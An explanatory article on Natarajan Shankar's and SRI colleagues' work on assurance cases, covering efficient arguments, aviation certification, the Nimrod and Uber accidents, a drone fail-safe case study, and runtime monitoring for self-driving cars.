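# Natarajan Shankar's work on assurance cases with John Rushby and SRI colleagues

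## Assurance cases and Shankar's idea of an efficient argument

Natarajan Shankar is a computer scientist at SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California. He works on software that people's lives or secrets depend on, and on how its developers can show a sceptical outsider that it will behave correctly before anyone relies on it. Much of this work concerns assurance cases, which are structured arguments, based on evidence, that a system has some critical property. Engineers call them safety cases when the property is safety. John Rushby, a colleague at SRI, has written about them for many years, sometimes with Shankar and more often with others. Both began with conventional software, especially software that flies aircraft, and have since worked with Susmit Jha on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars. Rushby and Robin Bloomfield also developed a method that reviewers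 outside SRI have applied to a safety case for Google DeepMind's language models.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) divides an assurance case into three elements: a claim about the system, evidence about how its makers designed and built it, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. Each step of the argument justifies one claim from evidence, subclaims, or both, so the argument is roughly a tree, with the main claim at the top and test results, measurements and proofs at the bottom.

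A thermostat is enough to show the parts. Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) use one in *DesCert*, the report of a project that Shankar led. The top claim is that a heated room, once warm, stays between a lower and an upper limit. Take only the lower limit. The heater comes on when the thermometer reads slightly above it, and the designer has to decide how large that margin should be. The case needs these subclaims:

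- The thermometer is never wrong by more than ε degrees.
- The room never cools faster than ρ degrees per second.
- The heater starts within τ seconds of the moment the reading should trigger it.
- The heater, once on, warms the room faster than the room loses heat. (This one is easy to forget.)

The argument step is arithmetic. At worst the thermometer reads ε too high, so the room is already ε colder than the trigger point when the reading crosses it, and the room loses another ρτ before the heater responds. The claim therefore holds if the margin is at least ε + ρτ. Calibration records provide the evidence for ε, measurements of the room for ρ, and timing analysis for τ. Shankar and colleagues get a delay of 0.7 seconds by adding half a second for a controller that runs twice a second, a tenth for a sensor that samples ten times a second, and a tenth for the message between them. If the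 room cools by at most 0.1 degrees a second and the thermometer is accurate to within 0.2 degrees, the margin must be at least 0.27 degrees. A reviewer can dispute the calibration records without disputing the arithmetic, and can see at once which claim loses its support if the records are wrong.

Safety cases spread through British industry after disasters. An explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, and the public inquiry recommended that operators argue for the safety of their own installations instead of following a permit system. Rushby writes that reportable accidents in the UK offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade. That is encouraging, but safety cases may not explain all of the drop, since an industry changes many things at once after such a disaster.

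### The other route: DO-178C

Civil aviation mostly certifies software differently, using DO-178C, guidance that the American standards body RTCA completed in 2011 and that American and European regulators accept. Developers first grade the software by the worst effect its failure could have. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives. Level B (hazardous) has 69, level C (major) 62 and level D (minor) 26. Level E, where failure has no effect on safety, has none. The objectives cover activities such as reviewing, testing and tracing requirements to code, and the developer gives the certifier evidence on each objective.

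Standards of this kind specify the evidence but leave the claims and the argument implicit. Rushby and Shankar gave an example in *Assurance for Complex Systems*, a joint presentation to NASA in 2009. Aviation guidance calls for a demanding measure of test coverage, known as MC/DC, under which tests must show that each condition in a program's decisions can change the outcome by itself. A high score could be evidence of good testing or of good requirements from which the tests came, and without a stated argument nobody can tell whether a given score meets the intent. Holloway and Graydon (2018), two NASA researchers, reconstructed the whole unstated case behind the guidance in *Explicate '78*, level by level. They found that the reasons linking evidence to conclusions were hard to discern, and that the case depends heavily on a separate safety process and on the system requirements being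 right.

DO-178C still has a good record. Rushby wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious aircraft incident to faulty software, only to faulty requirements that the software then implemented. In an overview of his work on SRI International's website, he says that in the two later Boeing 737 MAX crashes, too, the software met its requirements as far as anyone knew, and the fault was in the design of the surrounding system. This record supports the fairly narrow conclusion that the process gets code to match its requirements. The evidence comes from past systems and methods, so it becomes less relevant as both change.

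A custom-made assurance case gets less scrutiny than a standard, because a whole industry examines the standard and perhaps only the developer and one regulator will ever read the case. Rushby called this his largest concern and recommended that most cases start from templates that a wider community has already examined.

### Shankar, Rushby and the ARCOS programme

Shankar and Rushby came to assurance cases from mathematical logic. With Sam Owre and Friedrich von Henke, they designed PVS, the Prototype Verification System, which they described in a 1995 paper. PVS is a proof assistant. A person states a theorem about a design and constructs a proof, and the program checks every step.

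Their 2009 presentation shows what they thought this training could contribute to safety. They described an emergency in February 2005, when two engines of an Airbus A340 flamed out near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London. The aircraft had two fuel computers, which compared their health so that the healthier one could send commands over the data bus. Both had faults, and the comparison selected the one that could not send commands over the bus at all. The backup systems stayed idle because the computers did not report that both had failed. This design error had passed rigorous certification. Rushby and Shankar suggested that certification might owe part of its success to factors not written into any standard, such as a conservative safety culture, and that outsourcing and the pace of innovation were weakening these factors.

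Their remedy was to make the argument explicit and, where possible, formal. To prove that a system meets a requirement, one has to list every assumption the proof uses. An analyst can then ask what would make each assumption false and what would happen if it were. They also argued that a good architecture "supports and enforces the safety case" by allowing components to interact only through known channels, an idea that became central to Shankar's later work.

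Shankar (2014) argued in a talk, *Assurance-Driven Design of Cyber-Physical Systems*, that the assurance case should drive the design. The DesCert report later gave the practical reason. People who certify a finished product tend to look for confirmation that it is sound, and any gap they do find by then is likely to cost too much to fix.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded work to try this at scale. It announced the Automated Rapid Certification Of Software (ARCOS) programme in May 2019 (DARPA, 2019). Human evaluators had more evidence than they could absorb, differed in their expertise and biases, and had to evaluate a component afresh for every system that used it. The agency's programme page, *Automated Rapid Certification Of Software*, gives the aim as automating the evaluation of evidence so that certifiers can quickly decide whether a system's risk is acceptable.

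ARCOS split the work into generating evidence, curating it, and building and assessing assurance cases from it. Shankar led DesCert (Design for Certification), a project of SRI, Honeywell and the University of Washington that generated evidence for new software. GE Research built the database that stored the evidence. The Clarissa project, run by Honeywell, the British safety consultancy Adelard, SRI and the University of Texas at Dallas, worked on building and assessing the cases. Rushby and Bloomfield (of Adelard and City, University of London) developed Assurance 2.0, the method Clarissa's tools are based on. They wrote *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) as members of the Clarissa team.

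The DesCert and Clarissa projects were separate but overlapped. Srivatsan Varadarajan and Anitha Murugesan of Honeywell co-wrote both the DesCert report and, with Bloomfield and others, the main Clarissa paper, *CLARISSA*. Shankar did not co-write that paper or the Assurance 2.0 papers, so crediting him with their method would be a mistake.

### The Nimrod accident

Shankar's own contribution to the theory starts from a safety case that failed. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Helmand province in Afghanistan, about 90 seconds after taking on fuel from another aircraft. All fourteen people aboard died. Fuel had leaked around the refuelling system and touched an exposed part of the ducts carrying air at 470°C. The main duct dated from the aircraft's original design. BAE, the manufacturer, had added air-to-air refuelling in 1982 and upgraded it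 in 1989. The safety case it prepared between 2001 and 2004, in consultation with the defence company QinetiQ, missed the danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official investigation, blamed the people who produced the safety case. *Software Assurance*, a set of slides by Shankar and Bhatt, quotes him describing incompetence, complacency and cynicism. He found that those involved assumed an aircraft that had flown for thirty years was "safe anyway", and the safety case became a paperwork exercise. He concluded that a proper safety case would have prevented the loss.

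Shankar draws a different lesson, about how the argument should be structured. Accidents can result from poor regulation, bad management, bad design or neglected maintenance. A case that tried to cover all of these in full would convince nobody, because no evaluator would have the resources to find its flaws. The DesCert report argues that the Nimrod's long safety case drew attention away from a simple rule, that fuel and ignition must not meet outside the combustion chamber. An argument built on that rule would have required designers and maintenance crews to keep anything hot physically and thermally apart from fuel, and any departure would have been easy to spot.

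Haddon-Cave's findings leave room for doubt about whether the simpler argument would have saved XV230, since a complacent team can assert a simple rule as carelessly as it fills in a long form. But a simple rule is easier to refute. An outsider can disprove the statement that no hot duct runs beside a fuel tank by looking at the aircraft, without mastering the rest of the document.

### What makes an argument efficient

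Shankar calls an argument efficient when a sceptical reviewer can easily find any flaws by examining the individual steps, without having to test or analyse the complete system. In his slides for *Composing High-Assurance Software with the Evidential Tool Bus*, he describes this as "fail-big, fail-easy". Efficiency in this sense concerns the reviewer's effort and has little to do with the argument's length or how quickly the developer can write it.

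The DesCert report lists design strategies that help make an argument efficient. Claims should be precise enough to refute, such as that a room stays between 18 and 22 degrees rather than that it stays comfortable. The models and assumptions must be checkable against the world, as a thermometer's stated accuracy is. The developer should prefer reusable tools, so that many projects share the effort of showing that a tool works. The architecture should keep functions separate, so that a reviewer can examine one without worrying about hidden effects from another. Rigorous reasoning has to connect all this to the top claim. Shankar applies these strategies to designing systems as much as to writing arguments. He thinks designers should avoid a feature if there is no efficient argument that it is safe.

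The preference for reusable tools rests on Shankar's view that claims should have a large falsification space, meaning a wide range of cases in which someone could show the claim to be false. A modest claim about one program gives a sceptic little to test, and if it is false, the error may go undetected because nobody came across the one case that breaks it. A developer under pressure would naturally choose such a claim anyway, because there are few ways for it to be wrong.

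The DesCert report presents two contrasts. In the first, several programs share a computer and the developer must show that none can interfere with another. The developer could analyse every memory access each program makes, but ten programs would need ten analyses, and more whenever a program changed. Alternatively, the developer could run them all on a separation kernel, a small piece of system software that confines each program to its own memory and allows only authorised communication. The argument then depends on the kernel being correct. Proving that may take substantial work, but the same proof covers all ten programs and can be reused for other systems, and interference between any two programs on the kernel would show that a claim was false.

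The second contrast concerns programs that crash because they misuse data, for example by treating a number as a memory address. A team can inspect each program for such errors, or it can write in a language with a strong type system and let a typechecker, a tool that examines programs before they run, reject the faulty ones. The typechecker is sound if no program it accepts can fail in the ways the type system rules out. Soundness is a claim about every program, so any bug that lets one bad program through refutes it, even a bug that could never affect the team's own project. Shankar counts that as an advantage, because people who have never heard of the project are, in effect, testing part of its assurance case.

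One objection to reuse is that it concentrates risk. An error in a popular kernel or typechecker undermines every system that relies on it, while an error in one team's memory analysis harms only that team's system. Shankar and colleagues do not raise this objection in the DesCert report, but their account of the typechecker provides a reply. Every use of a shared tool also tests it, so a flaw in the tool has far more chances to be found than a flaw in an analysis that one team performs once.

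The reply is a good one, but it depends on users noticing failures. Users notice immediately when a typechecker rejects a valid program, but when it accepts a faulty one, they may see no symptom until the program misbehaves, and even then they may blame something else. Ten thousand similar uses may also exercise only the same few features. Heavy use is therefore evidence that a tool works correctly, but not a substitute for assuring it directly. Aviation guidance already reflects this in DO-330, a companion document to DO-178C that deals entirely with qualifying software tools. Even with a correct tool, the developer of a particular system still has to show that the kernel's assumptions hold on its hardware and that the version on board is the one that was verified.

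Reuse must also lower the total cost. Suppose assuring a shared tool costs T, applying it to one project costs a, and a one-off argument for the same claim costs c. Over n projects, the tool is cheaper when T/n + a is less than c. Shankar and colleagues concede that T can be large, so the tool is cheaper only if n is large enough. They propose essentially this comparison as the way to quantify efficiency, but postpone it until there are enough data on certification costs, and they report no measurement. Varadarajan (2024), presenting the project's work two years later in *Property-Driven Continuous Assurance of Software Designs*, defined the measure as the "amortized cost of falsification". This is slightly different, because it measures a sceptic's cost of finding a flaw instead of a developer's cost of making the case. He illustrated it with partitioned operating systems and type-safe languages,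 but gave no cost figures for either.

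## Building evidence for a drone's fail-safe software

The DesCert team tried its approach on a module that takes over when a drone's flight goes wrong. ArduCopter, an open-source autopilot for helicopters and multirotor drones, already had a basic fail-safe inside its main control loop. Shankar and colleagues designed a separate one, the Advanced Fail Safe, to run on a second "companion" computer. The drone flies a surveillance mission through preset waypoints without a pilot. Every 100 milliseconds, the module checks for problems and orders a recovery if it finds any. The module is conventional software with no machine learning, and the team worked with a simulated drone.

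The module handles six kinds of emergency. Three are breaches of a geofence, the invisible boundary the drone must stay inside. The table lists all six from highest priority to lowest.

| Emergency | Response |
|---|---|
| Low battery | Return to the launch site, or land at once if the charge is below a second, lower threshold |
| No GPS signal for 3 seconds | Hover for 5 seconds. If the signal does not return, fly to the last completed waypoint on inertial sensors and land |
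| Breach of the altitude limit, the range limit or the polygon boundary | Try for 5 seconds to get back inside by a set margin, then continue the mission. If that fails, land |
| No signal from the ground station for 3 seconds | Go to a preset rally point and try to reconnect for 5 seconds. If that fails, or this is the third disruption, return to the launch site |

### The claim and its assumptions

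The top-level claim uses what Shankar and colleagues call the eight-variables model. Four of the variables are visible from outside the system: the environment (such as wind and terrain), the pose of the drone (its position, altitude and so on), the operator's commands, and the operator's display. The other four are internal. Sensors measure monitored quantities, such as battery charge, and convert them into digital inputs. The software computes digital outputs, and actuators turn those into controlled quantities, such as thrust. The claim is an implication:

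> environment model AND plant model AND sensor accuracy AND actuator response AND operator model AND controller specification IMPLIES requirement

The plant is the physical system being controlled, here the drone. Each term limits how certain variables can relate to each other. Sensor accuracy, for example, limits how much an input can differ from the quantity it measures. The controller specification defines which outputs the software must produce from its inputs and the operator's commands.

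DesCert's first phase concentrated on the controller specification and left the other terms as assumptions. For example, the team assumed that the planned route lay inside the geofence and that whoever set the battery thresholds had allowed enough charge to get home. It also used ArduCopter's flight code unchanged. The fail-safe gets its information about GPS, battery and fence breaches from that code, and can act only by sending it commands. If the flight code misreports the drone's position or fails to carry out a command to land, the drone can leave the geofence even though the fail-safe meets its specification. Running the fail-safe on a separate computer protects it from a crash of the main one, but does not give it an independent source for the drone's position.

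The thermostat from the same report shows how such assumptions enter the reasoning. Its margin Δ had to cover the sensor error ε plus the cooling during the delay, ρτ, a total of 0.27 degrees. Shankar and colleagues instead print the condition that (Low + Δ − ε)/ρ must be less than τ, which looks like a slip. With a lower limit of 18 degrees, the left side is 180.7 seconds and the delay τ is 0.7 seconds, so the condition would reject a safe margin.

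Low should not be there, and the inequality is reversed. The shortest time the room could take to cool to the limit is (Δ − ε)/ρ, which must be at least τ. The error does little harm because the surrounding explanation is sound and a reader can find the error by checking one step.

The designer also has to stop the heater from switching on and off too often. Suppose the room must stay between 18 and 22 degrees. The heater comes on at 18.27 and goes off at 21.73, a gap of 3.46 degrees. Sensor error could reduce that gap by 0.2 degrees at each end, so the room has to change by at least 3.06 degrees between one switch and the next. At 0.1 degrees a second, that takes at least 30.6 seconds.

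### Radler's timing guarantees

The thermostat's 0.7 seconds depends on how often each component runs and how long messages take. Radler, SRI's framework for building such systems, makes limits on both part of the design. A developer divides the software into nodes that run periodically, each with a minimum and maximum time between runs. Nodes communicate through topics. Only one node can publish on a topic, but any number can subscribe, and each subscription has a maximum delay. On each run, a node reads its mailbox, applies a function to the contents and publishes the results. A contract (a precondition and a postcondition) defines what that function must do.

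The argument for the controller specification therefore has two parts, the contracts and the timing properties of the architecture. Researchers have proved the timing properties in PVS for every system that fits Radler's model, so a developer only has to supply the numbers for a given system.

One of these results concerns failure detection. Suppose a node publishes battery readings every 200 to 220 milliseconds, messages take at most 15 milliseconds to arrive, and the subscriber runs every 90 to 100 milliseconds. If the publisher is working, the subscriber goes at most 220 + 15 = 235 milliseconds without a new message. Three periods without a message last at least 270 milliseconds, so after three silent periods the subscriber can conclude that the publisher has failed or that something has broken a timing assumption. Two are not enough, because they could last only 180 milliseconds. In general,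 the subscriber must wait for k silent periods, where k times its minimum period exceeds the maximum delay plus the publisher's maximum period.

Another result bounds how many messages in a row a slow subscriber can miss when a fast publisher overwrites them. Suppose a publisher waits at least 20 milliseconds between messages, the maximum delay is again 15 milliseconds, and the subscriber runs at least once every 100 milliseconds. The bound depends on the smallest number of whole 20-millisecond periods that exceeds 15 + 100 milliseconds, which is six. If the mailbox holds one message, the subscriber can miss at most five in a row, and a mailbox that holds six would prevent any loss. With the one-message mailbox, a publisher raising an alarm should repeat it in six consecutive messages. The result assumes that messages arrive in order, which Radler guarantees if the maximum delay is shorter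 than the publisher's minimum period, as it is here.

These theorems hold only if the actual computers and network keep to the stated limits. Radler generates the code that connects the nodes and can add runtime checks for late messages. Shankar and colleagues write that such checks are often the only way to validate the timing figures. On the drone, the guarantees cover messages between the fail-safe and a gateway node on the companion computer. The gateway communicates with the flight code over MAVLink, a protocol that does not guarantee delivery, so the gateway may have to repeat a command until the flight code acknowledges it. The first phase did not examine the gateway.

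### From requirements to tests and model checking

The team wrote the fail-safe's requirements in CLEAR, a language that reads like English but has a strict grammar. One requirement might be that a microwave oven heats food while cooking, and another that it switches off the heating when the door is open. These conflict if someone opens the door during cooking. A tool called Text2Test detects such conflicts, as well as combinations of inputs that no requirement covers.

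The team found problems while writing the requirements, before running any tools. Under the original plan, a drone with a low battery would fly back to the launch site, which it cannot do without GPS. Since the plan ranked low battery above GPS loss, a drone with both problems would have tried to return. The team added a separate state in which such a drone lands immediately. The plan also gave the three kinds of fence breach equal priority, so it was unclear which response should take precedence if two occurred together. The team put altitude first, then the polygon boundary, then range.

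Text2Test then found no contradictions, but it reported gaps. For example, the battery requirements specified no command for the drone when GPS was available and the battery was at 51%. The team explained that this was normal flight, which a different set of requirements covered. The explanation is fair, but it shows that the tool analysed each set separately, so it could have missed a conflict between two sets.

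The same tool generates tests. A requirement might be to output x while some condition holds and y otherwise. If a test gives x and y the same value, a program that takes the wrong branch will still pass, so Text2Test makes them different. It works backwards to find inputs to the whole component that produce those values, and forwards to an output the tester can observe. The team argues that tests generated this way satisfy the DO-178C criteria for testing against requirements. The DesCert report shows tests generated for the fail-safe but gives no results from running them on the fail-safe's code.

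Text2Test also translates the requirements into a model for Sally, SRI's model checker, a program that tries to prove that a property holds in every state the model can reach. If the property fails, Sally can produce a sequence of steps that breaks it. The team verified four properties:

- If the battery is below a threshold, the fail-safe is not in its normal state.
- The same is true if GPS has failed more than the permitted number of times.
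- The same is true after more than three communication disruptions.
- In normal operation, the fail-safe takes its state from the ground station's message.

The first three claims establish that the module leaves its normal state, but not that it chooses the right recovery. The battery query printed in the report also fixes the charge at 19, so it covers one value instead of every value below the threshold. In Shankar's terms, it has a small falsification space. The report describes no Sally property for the geofence requirements, although the team's highest-priority mission objective was to protect people and property by keeping the drone inside the fence.

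The evidence from source code is even thinner. The University of Washington's Checker Framework, which adds type checks to Java programs, found an inconsistency in BeepBeep3, the library the team used for safety monitoring. One file declared that a function never returned an empty value, but another defined it to return one. SRI's SeaHorn analysed five C programs unrelated to the drone, of 5,000 to 50,000 lines each, and proved that about 60% of the non-trivial pointer accesses could not be null. These results show that the tools can find or exclude real errors, but they provide little evidence about the fail-safe itself, whose main functions are in C++. The team acknowledges that it made no systematic effort to generate evidence from source code.

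### Ontic types

Some errors get past an ordinary typechecker because the data has the right form but the wrong meaning. For example, a program can store both a drone's speed relative to the air (air speed) and its speed over the ground (ground speed) as decimal numbers in metres per second. Suppose the drone flies at an air speed of 15 metres per second into a 10-metre-per-second headwind, towards a rally point 600 metres away. Its ground speed is 5 metres per second, so the trip takes 120 seconds. A program that used air speed by mistake would expect 40 seconds and could badly underestimate the battery charge needed.

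Ontic types label data with what it represents, so that a tool can reject a mix-up like this one. The labels can also distinguish encrypted from unencrypted data, or checked from unchecked input. Shankar wants the same labels to follow data from the requirements through the design to the code, but after the first phase the team had not yet defined a framework for this.

Checking ontic types cannot catch every misuse of correctly labelled data. For the fail-safe, the team added a type for three-dimensional positions and an operation for the distance between them. The formula printed in the DesCert report subtracts the squares of the coordinates instead of squaring their differences. By that formula, the points (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0) would be zero metres apart. The tool may well compute distance correctly, but checking that both arguments are positions would not reveal the error in the formula.

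### Keeping track of the evidence

All these tools produce files, and a certifier has to know which file supports which claim. DesCert put its evidence into RACK (Rapid Assurance Curation Kit), the database GE Research built for the ARCOS programme. RACK organises evidence by an ontology, a fixed vocabulary of things and relations. It records which activity generated a file, which other file it derives from, and which person or tool carried out the activity. DesCert added properties to this vocabulary. A certifier can start with a hazard, find the property meant to prevent it, and follow the links to the requirements, the Sally model and the result. Other ARCOS teams used the evidence to build prototype assurance cases, and Clarissa made a case for the same drone.

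Shankar has also developed a more general framework, the Evidential Tool Bus, for combining results from different tools into an argument. The drone study used another tool to manage its workflow, Baseline DesCert, which collected evidence each time a developer built the software. The tool bus uses rules written in Datalog, a simple logic programming language. Ruess and Shankar (2025), in *Shift left / Shift up*, give the general form:

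`claim :- assumption, subclaim1, subclaim2.`

The claim on the left of a rule holds if all the conditions on the right hold. To check some conditions, the bus runs a tool. An example in Shankar's earlier slides uses Yices, an SRI program that looks for values satisfying a formula or reports that there are none. The rules find every solution by running Yices to get one, excluding it and running Yices again. If the formula requires a whole number from 1 to 3, Yices finds the three solutions in three runs and reports on the fourth that none remain. The claim that the list is complete depends on all four runs, and the bus keeps the chain of rules and results as a proof that others can inspect.

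The bus identifies files through Git, a version-control system, so a claim refers to an exact version of a program. If the program changes, earlier results no longer automatically apply. Signed attestations record who or what vouches for each result. These records do not make a tool correct. If Yices wrongly reported that no solutions remained, the bus would preserve a signed argument for a false claim, but a reviewer who learned of the bug could find which claims depended on that run.

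### What the tools still lack

That dependence on tools is the weakest part of the DesCert study. Of the tools that generated evidence, only HiLiTE, the Honeywell program that Text2Test uses to create tests, had been through qualification. Shankar and colleagues decided that qualifying the others under DO-330 would cost too much and distract from the research. This is reasonable for a prototype, but an efficient argument relies on tools that are already assured, and most of that assurance work remained to be done.

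The translation from CLEAR to Sally is a particular concern because a proof about the Sally model supports a claim about the requirements only if the translation preserves their meaning, and nobody had certified that it did. The team checked for rapid switching between modes in both Text2Test's model and the Sally version, and compared the results. The comparison is useful evidence for one property, but a translation error could still affect others. The team also lists narrower limits. It had tried CLEAR on only a few case studies, Sally could check only properties that must hold at every step, and the project tracked only some of the DO-178C objectives for levels C and D, the less demanding end of the scale.

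The second phase extended the method to security. Shankar and Bhatt describe a vocabulary that links attacks to the weaknesses they exploit and the controls that block them. In one example, a developer labels the data reaching Log4j, a widely used logging library, as "untainted", meaning that no unchecked outside input can reach the library. The Checker Framework must then confirm this in the code. Shankar and Bhatt explain the design in their slides but give no figures for vulnerabilities found or certification time saved.

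### Software written by AI

In a May 2025 presentation, Ruess and Shankar warned that code and attacks generated by current language models were "likely to make matters worse". They recommended verifying the specification before generating code from it with a trusted tool. PVS2C, for example, translates PVS specifications into C programs that are memory-safe and, by construction, do what the specification requires. Developers can check a design once in PVS and avoid verifying handwritten C, but they then depend on the translator being correct.

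SRI also uses language models in a more limited role. SRI International's *Formal Methods Program* (2025) lists CoProver, which uses one to help people construct proofs. A mistaken suggestion wastes time, but it should not get a false theorem accepted, because a proof assistant checks each step.

In two papers from 2026, AI does much more of the work. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, AI coding agents wrote security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification, and did the work needed to prove it correct. The SPARK prover established 49,280 proof obligations, the statements that must be true for the programs to meet their specifications. The cost of this kind of assurance fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs, and no human reviewed either. The researchers accepted the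 results only because a proof assistant or a verified checker had accepted them.

These projects suggest that the 2025 warning applies mainly to AI-written code that nobody verifies. They also fit Shankar's preference for reusable tools, since a sound checker can reject a bad proof whether a person or an AI wrote it. But a human still reviewed the specifications in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*. Ruess and Shankar call the specification the "Achilles' heel" of software development and say that errors are at least as common there as in the code. The drone's original low-battery rule had such an error. Even if an AI agent had implemented that rule correctly and proved the code matched it, a drone with a low battery and no GPS would still have tried to fly home.

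## Assuring a self-driving car whose perception is learned

The drone's fail-safe module accepted whatever position the flight code reported. The problem is harder for a self-driving car, which has to use cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to work out where the road goes and what else is on it. Neural networks do much of this, and because they learn from examples, there is no specification of a pedestrian to verify them against. In *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020) proposed a way to argue that such a car is safe without proving its networks correct. DARPA funded the work.

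Shankar and his colleagues divide the car's software into perception and action. Perception builds a world model, which is something like an annotated map of the car's surroundings. It includes the lanes, the signs, and the position, speed, type and likely intention of each nearby road user. Action uses the model to plan what to do. Planning may need AI, but checking a plan is easier. Given the model, a conventional program can calculate whether a manoeuvre could cause a collision, and engineers can assure that program by conventional means. But the program can't detect a collision with a cyclist the model leaves out, so assurance has to concentrate on the model.

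### Monitors and the model they need

The program that checks the plan is a monitor, a simpler, separately assured component that can override the main system. Jha and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitor.

An independent monitor has its own sensing and largely ignores the main system's plans. Automatic emergency braking, a familiar example, can be entirely conventional because radar detects fairly directly that something is close ahead. But ignoring the plans can do harm. If the car moves over to give a cyclist more room, a lane-keeping monitor might steer it back towards the cyclist. Jha and colleagues recommend independent monitors for last-second protection and for checking that the car is in conditions it was designed for, such as a freeway in daylight.

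For overall assurance, Jha and colleagues prefer an integrated monitor, which examines the plan several steps ahead and so needs a model nearly as rich as the main system's. If conventional software could build such a model, the main system would use that software too. A monitor with a cruder model will raise false alarms, and one that uses machine learning will need assurance for its own perception. They therefore let the monitor share the main system's model or build a variant of it from much the same sensors and software.

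The shared model has to be "safely approximate", meaning that any action that is safe in the model must also be safe in the world. The reverse need not hold. The model may show a plastic bag as a rock, which rules out a harmless manoeuvre, but it must not show a rock as a bag. Taken literally, this definition also allows a model in which no action is safe. Since a car at speed cannot do nothing, a complete case would need a further claim that the model always leaves the car some safe option.

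### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car had detected her more than five seconds earlier but kept reclassifying her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar |
| 5.2 | Other | Lidar |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Lidar |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Lidar |
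| 2.6 | Bicycle | Lidar |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Lidar |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Lidar |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. A single position cannot show which way something is moving, so the software never detected that she was crossing in front of the car. Jha and colleagues conclude that one new reading should not drastically change a model built from many.

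### Predicting what the sensors will report

Most perception software works from sensor data to objects. Jha and colleagues reverse the direction, using an approach called predictive processing, after a theory of how the brain perceives. The car still needs conventional perception to build its first model. After that, it repeats a cycle:

1. The software projects the model forward and predicts what each sensor should report next, such as where the lane markings will appear.
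2. Each sensor's software looks for what the model predicts and returns the difference, the prediction error.
3. If the error is small, the software adjusts the model slightly.
4. If the error is large, it counts as a surprise, and a second level of software investigates.

The small adjustments resemble those of a Kalman filter, a standard method in control engineering. For a single distance, the new estimate is the prediction plus K times the prediction error. K is P/(P + R), where P is the variance (a measure of uncertainty) of the prediction and R is the variance of the sensor. Suppose the model predicts that the next car is 20 metres ahead, with a variance of 1, and radar, with a variance of 3, measures 21 metres. K is then 0.25, so the estimate moves only to 20.25 metres.

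Predictive processing extends this to things like an object's type. The software can keep two models of an object, one as a cyclist and one as a pedestrian. Cyclists usually travel with the traffic and pedestrians across it. Someone crossing at 1.4 metres a second moves 0.7 metres sideways in half a second, so the cyclist model soon has larger prediction errors. In Arizona, this method could have used the victim's movement to help classify her.

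Surprise can also reveal an object that the detector fails to recognise. In June 2020, a Tesla in Taiwan hit an overturned truck. Such a truck would hide vehicles the car was tracking, and their disappearance would cause a large prediction error even if the car did not recognise the truck.

### The reasoning level

The second level contains knowledge such as traffic law and can reason about the scene. It can respond to a surprise by adjusting the sensors, the model or the world. In fog, it can stop looking for lane markings and infer the lanes from the movement of nearby cars. If the sun dazzles the cameras, it can move the car into a truck's shadow, which counts as adjusting the world.

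Adjusting the model takes more judgement. Suppose the car is on a freeway, following a van with a picture of a bicycle on its rear doors. As the car gets closer, the detector reports a bicycle. This is a surprise, because the model predicted a van. The second level has the information that the law bans bicycles from this freeway, and uses it to keep the object classified as a van.

It also tries to prevent surprises. If a truck blocks the view, the second level can add a low-probability "ghost" to the model, representing a vehicle that might be behind the truck. The car then avoids any manoeuvre that would be dangerous if that vehicle existed. When the view clears, the ghost either turns out to be a real vehicle or disappears, and the car is safe in both cases.

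### Testing the argument

The assurance case has two main branches. One must show that the model is safely approximate when prediction errors are small, and the other must show that the car's responses to large errors keep the model safely approximate.

The main threat to the small-error branch is a consistent blind spot. If the system cannot detect red cars, its model neither contains nor predicts any, and the sensors report none, so prediction error stays at zero until the collision. Jha and colleagues would rule out such faults during development by generating a simulated world, letting the system build its model from simulated sensor data, and comparing that model with the simulated world. They think a few million simulated miles, with some rain and fog, could give reasonable assurance.

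This test can expose errors that the car cannot detect while driving, because the developers know what is in the simulated world. But the simulator has to reproduce whatever makes the real object hard to see. The mileage estimate also assumes that a systemic fault affects a sizeable share of situations, as failing to see red cars would. A system that always missed overturned white trucks would have an equally persistent fault, but a few million miles of representative driving might never include such a truck.

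The large-error branch covers the possible causes. The underlying computer platform handles hardware faults. If one sensor briefly misreads the scene, the car extrapolates for a few frames or relies on its other sensors, on the assumption that different kinds of sensor fail independently. If errors persist or several sensors share them, the second level takes over. Jha and colleagues say that the second level only makes the model more conservative and so can only make it safer.

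That is true of the ghost but not of the van, because deciding that a "bicycle" is a van removes a slow, vulnerable road user from the model. Suppose a cyclist really is on the freeway, riding at 5 metres a second, and the car is 50 metres behind at 30 metres a second. The car would reach the cyclist in two seconds. The shrinking gap would soon contradict the van hypothesis and cause another surprise, but the car would have lost part of those two seconds. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2022), in slides also titled *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, make the weaker claim that the second level "typically" increases uncertainty. The second level could fix this problem by using their idea of ghosts to keep a possible cyclist in the model until the object's measured speed ruled one out.

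The 2020 paper is explicitly conceptual and contains no mathematics or case study. It does not specify, for instance, how large an error must be to count as a surprise.

### Experiments with surprise

Jha's group at SRI ran the experiments that followed, under the name Trinity, later TrinityAI. In *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models*, Roy, Cobb and colleagues built a two-layer monitor based on the 2020 proposal and thanked Rushby and Shankar for discussions.

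The lower layer learns what is normal for each class of object, both in the network's internal features and in which features most influenced its decision. It flags an image that is too far from normal on either measure. In one test, the researchers showed house numbers to a network trained to classify small photographs of animals and vehicles. With the monitor set to accept 95% of ordinary images, it rejected 83.7% of the house numbers, compared with 72.9% for the best earlier method. It beat that method in three of five such comparisons and lost in the other two.

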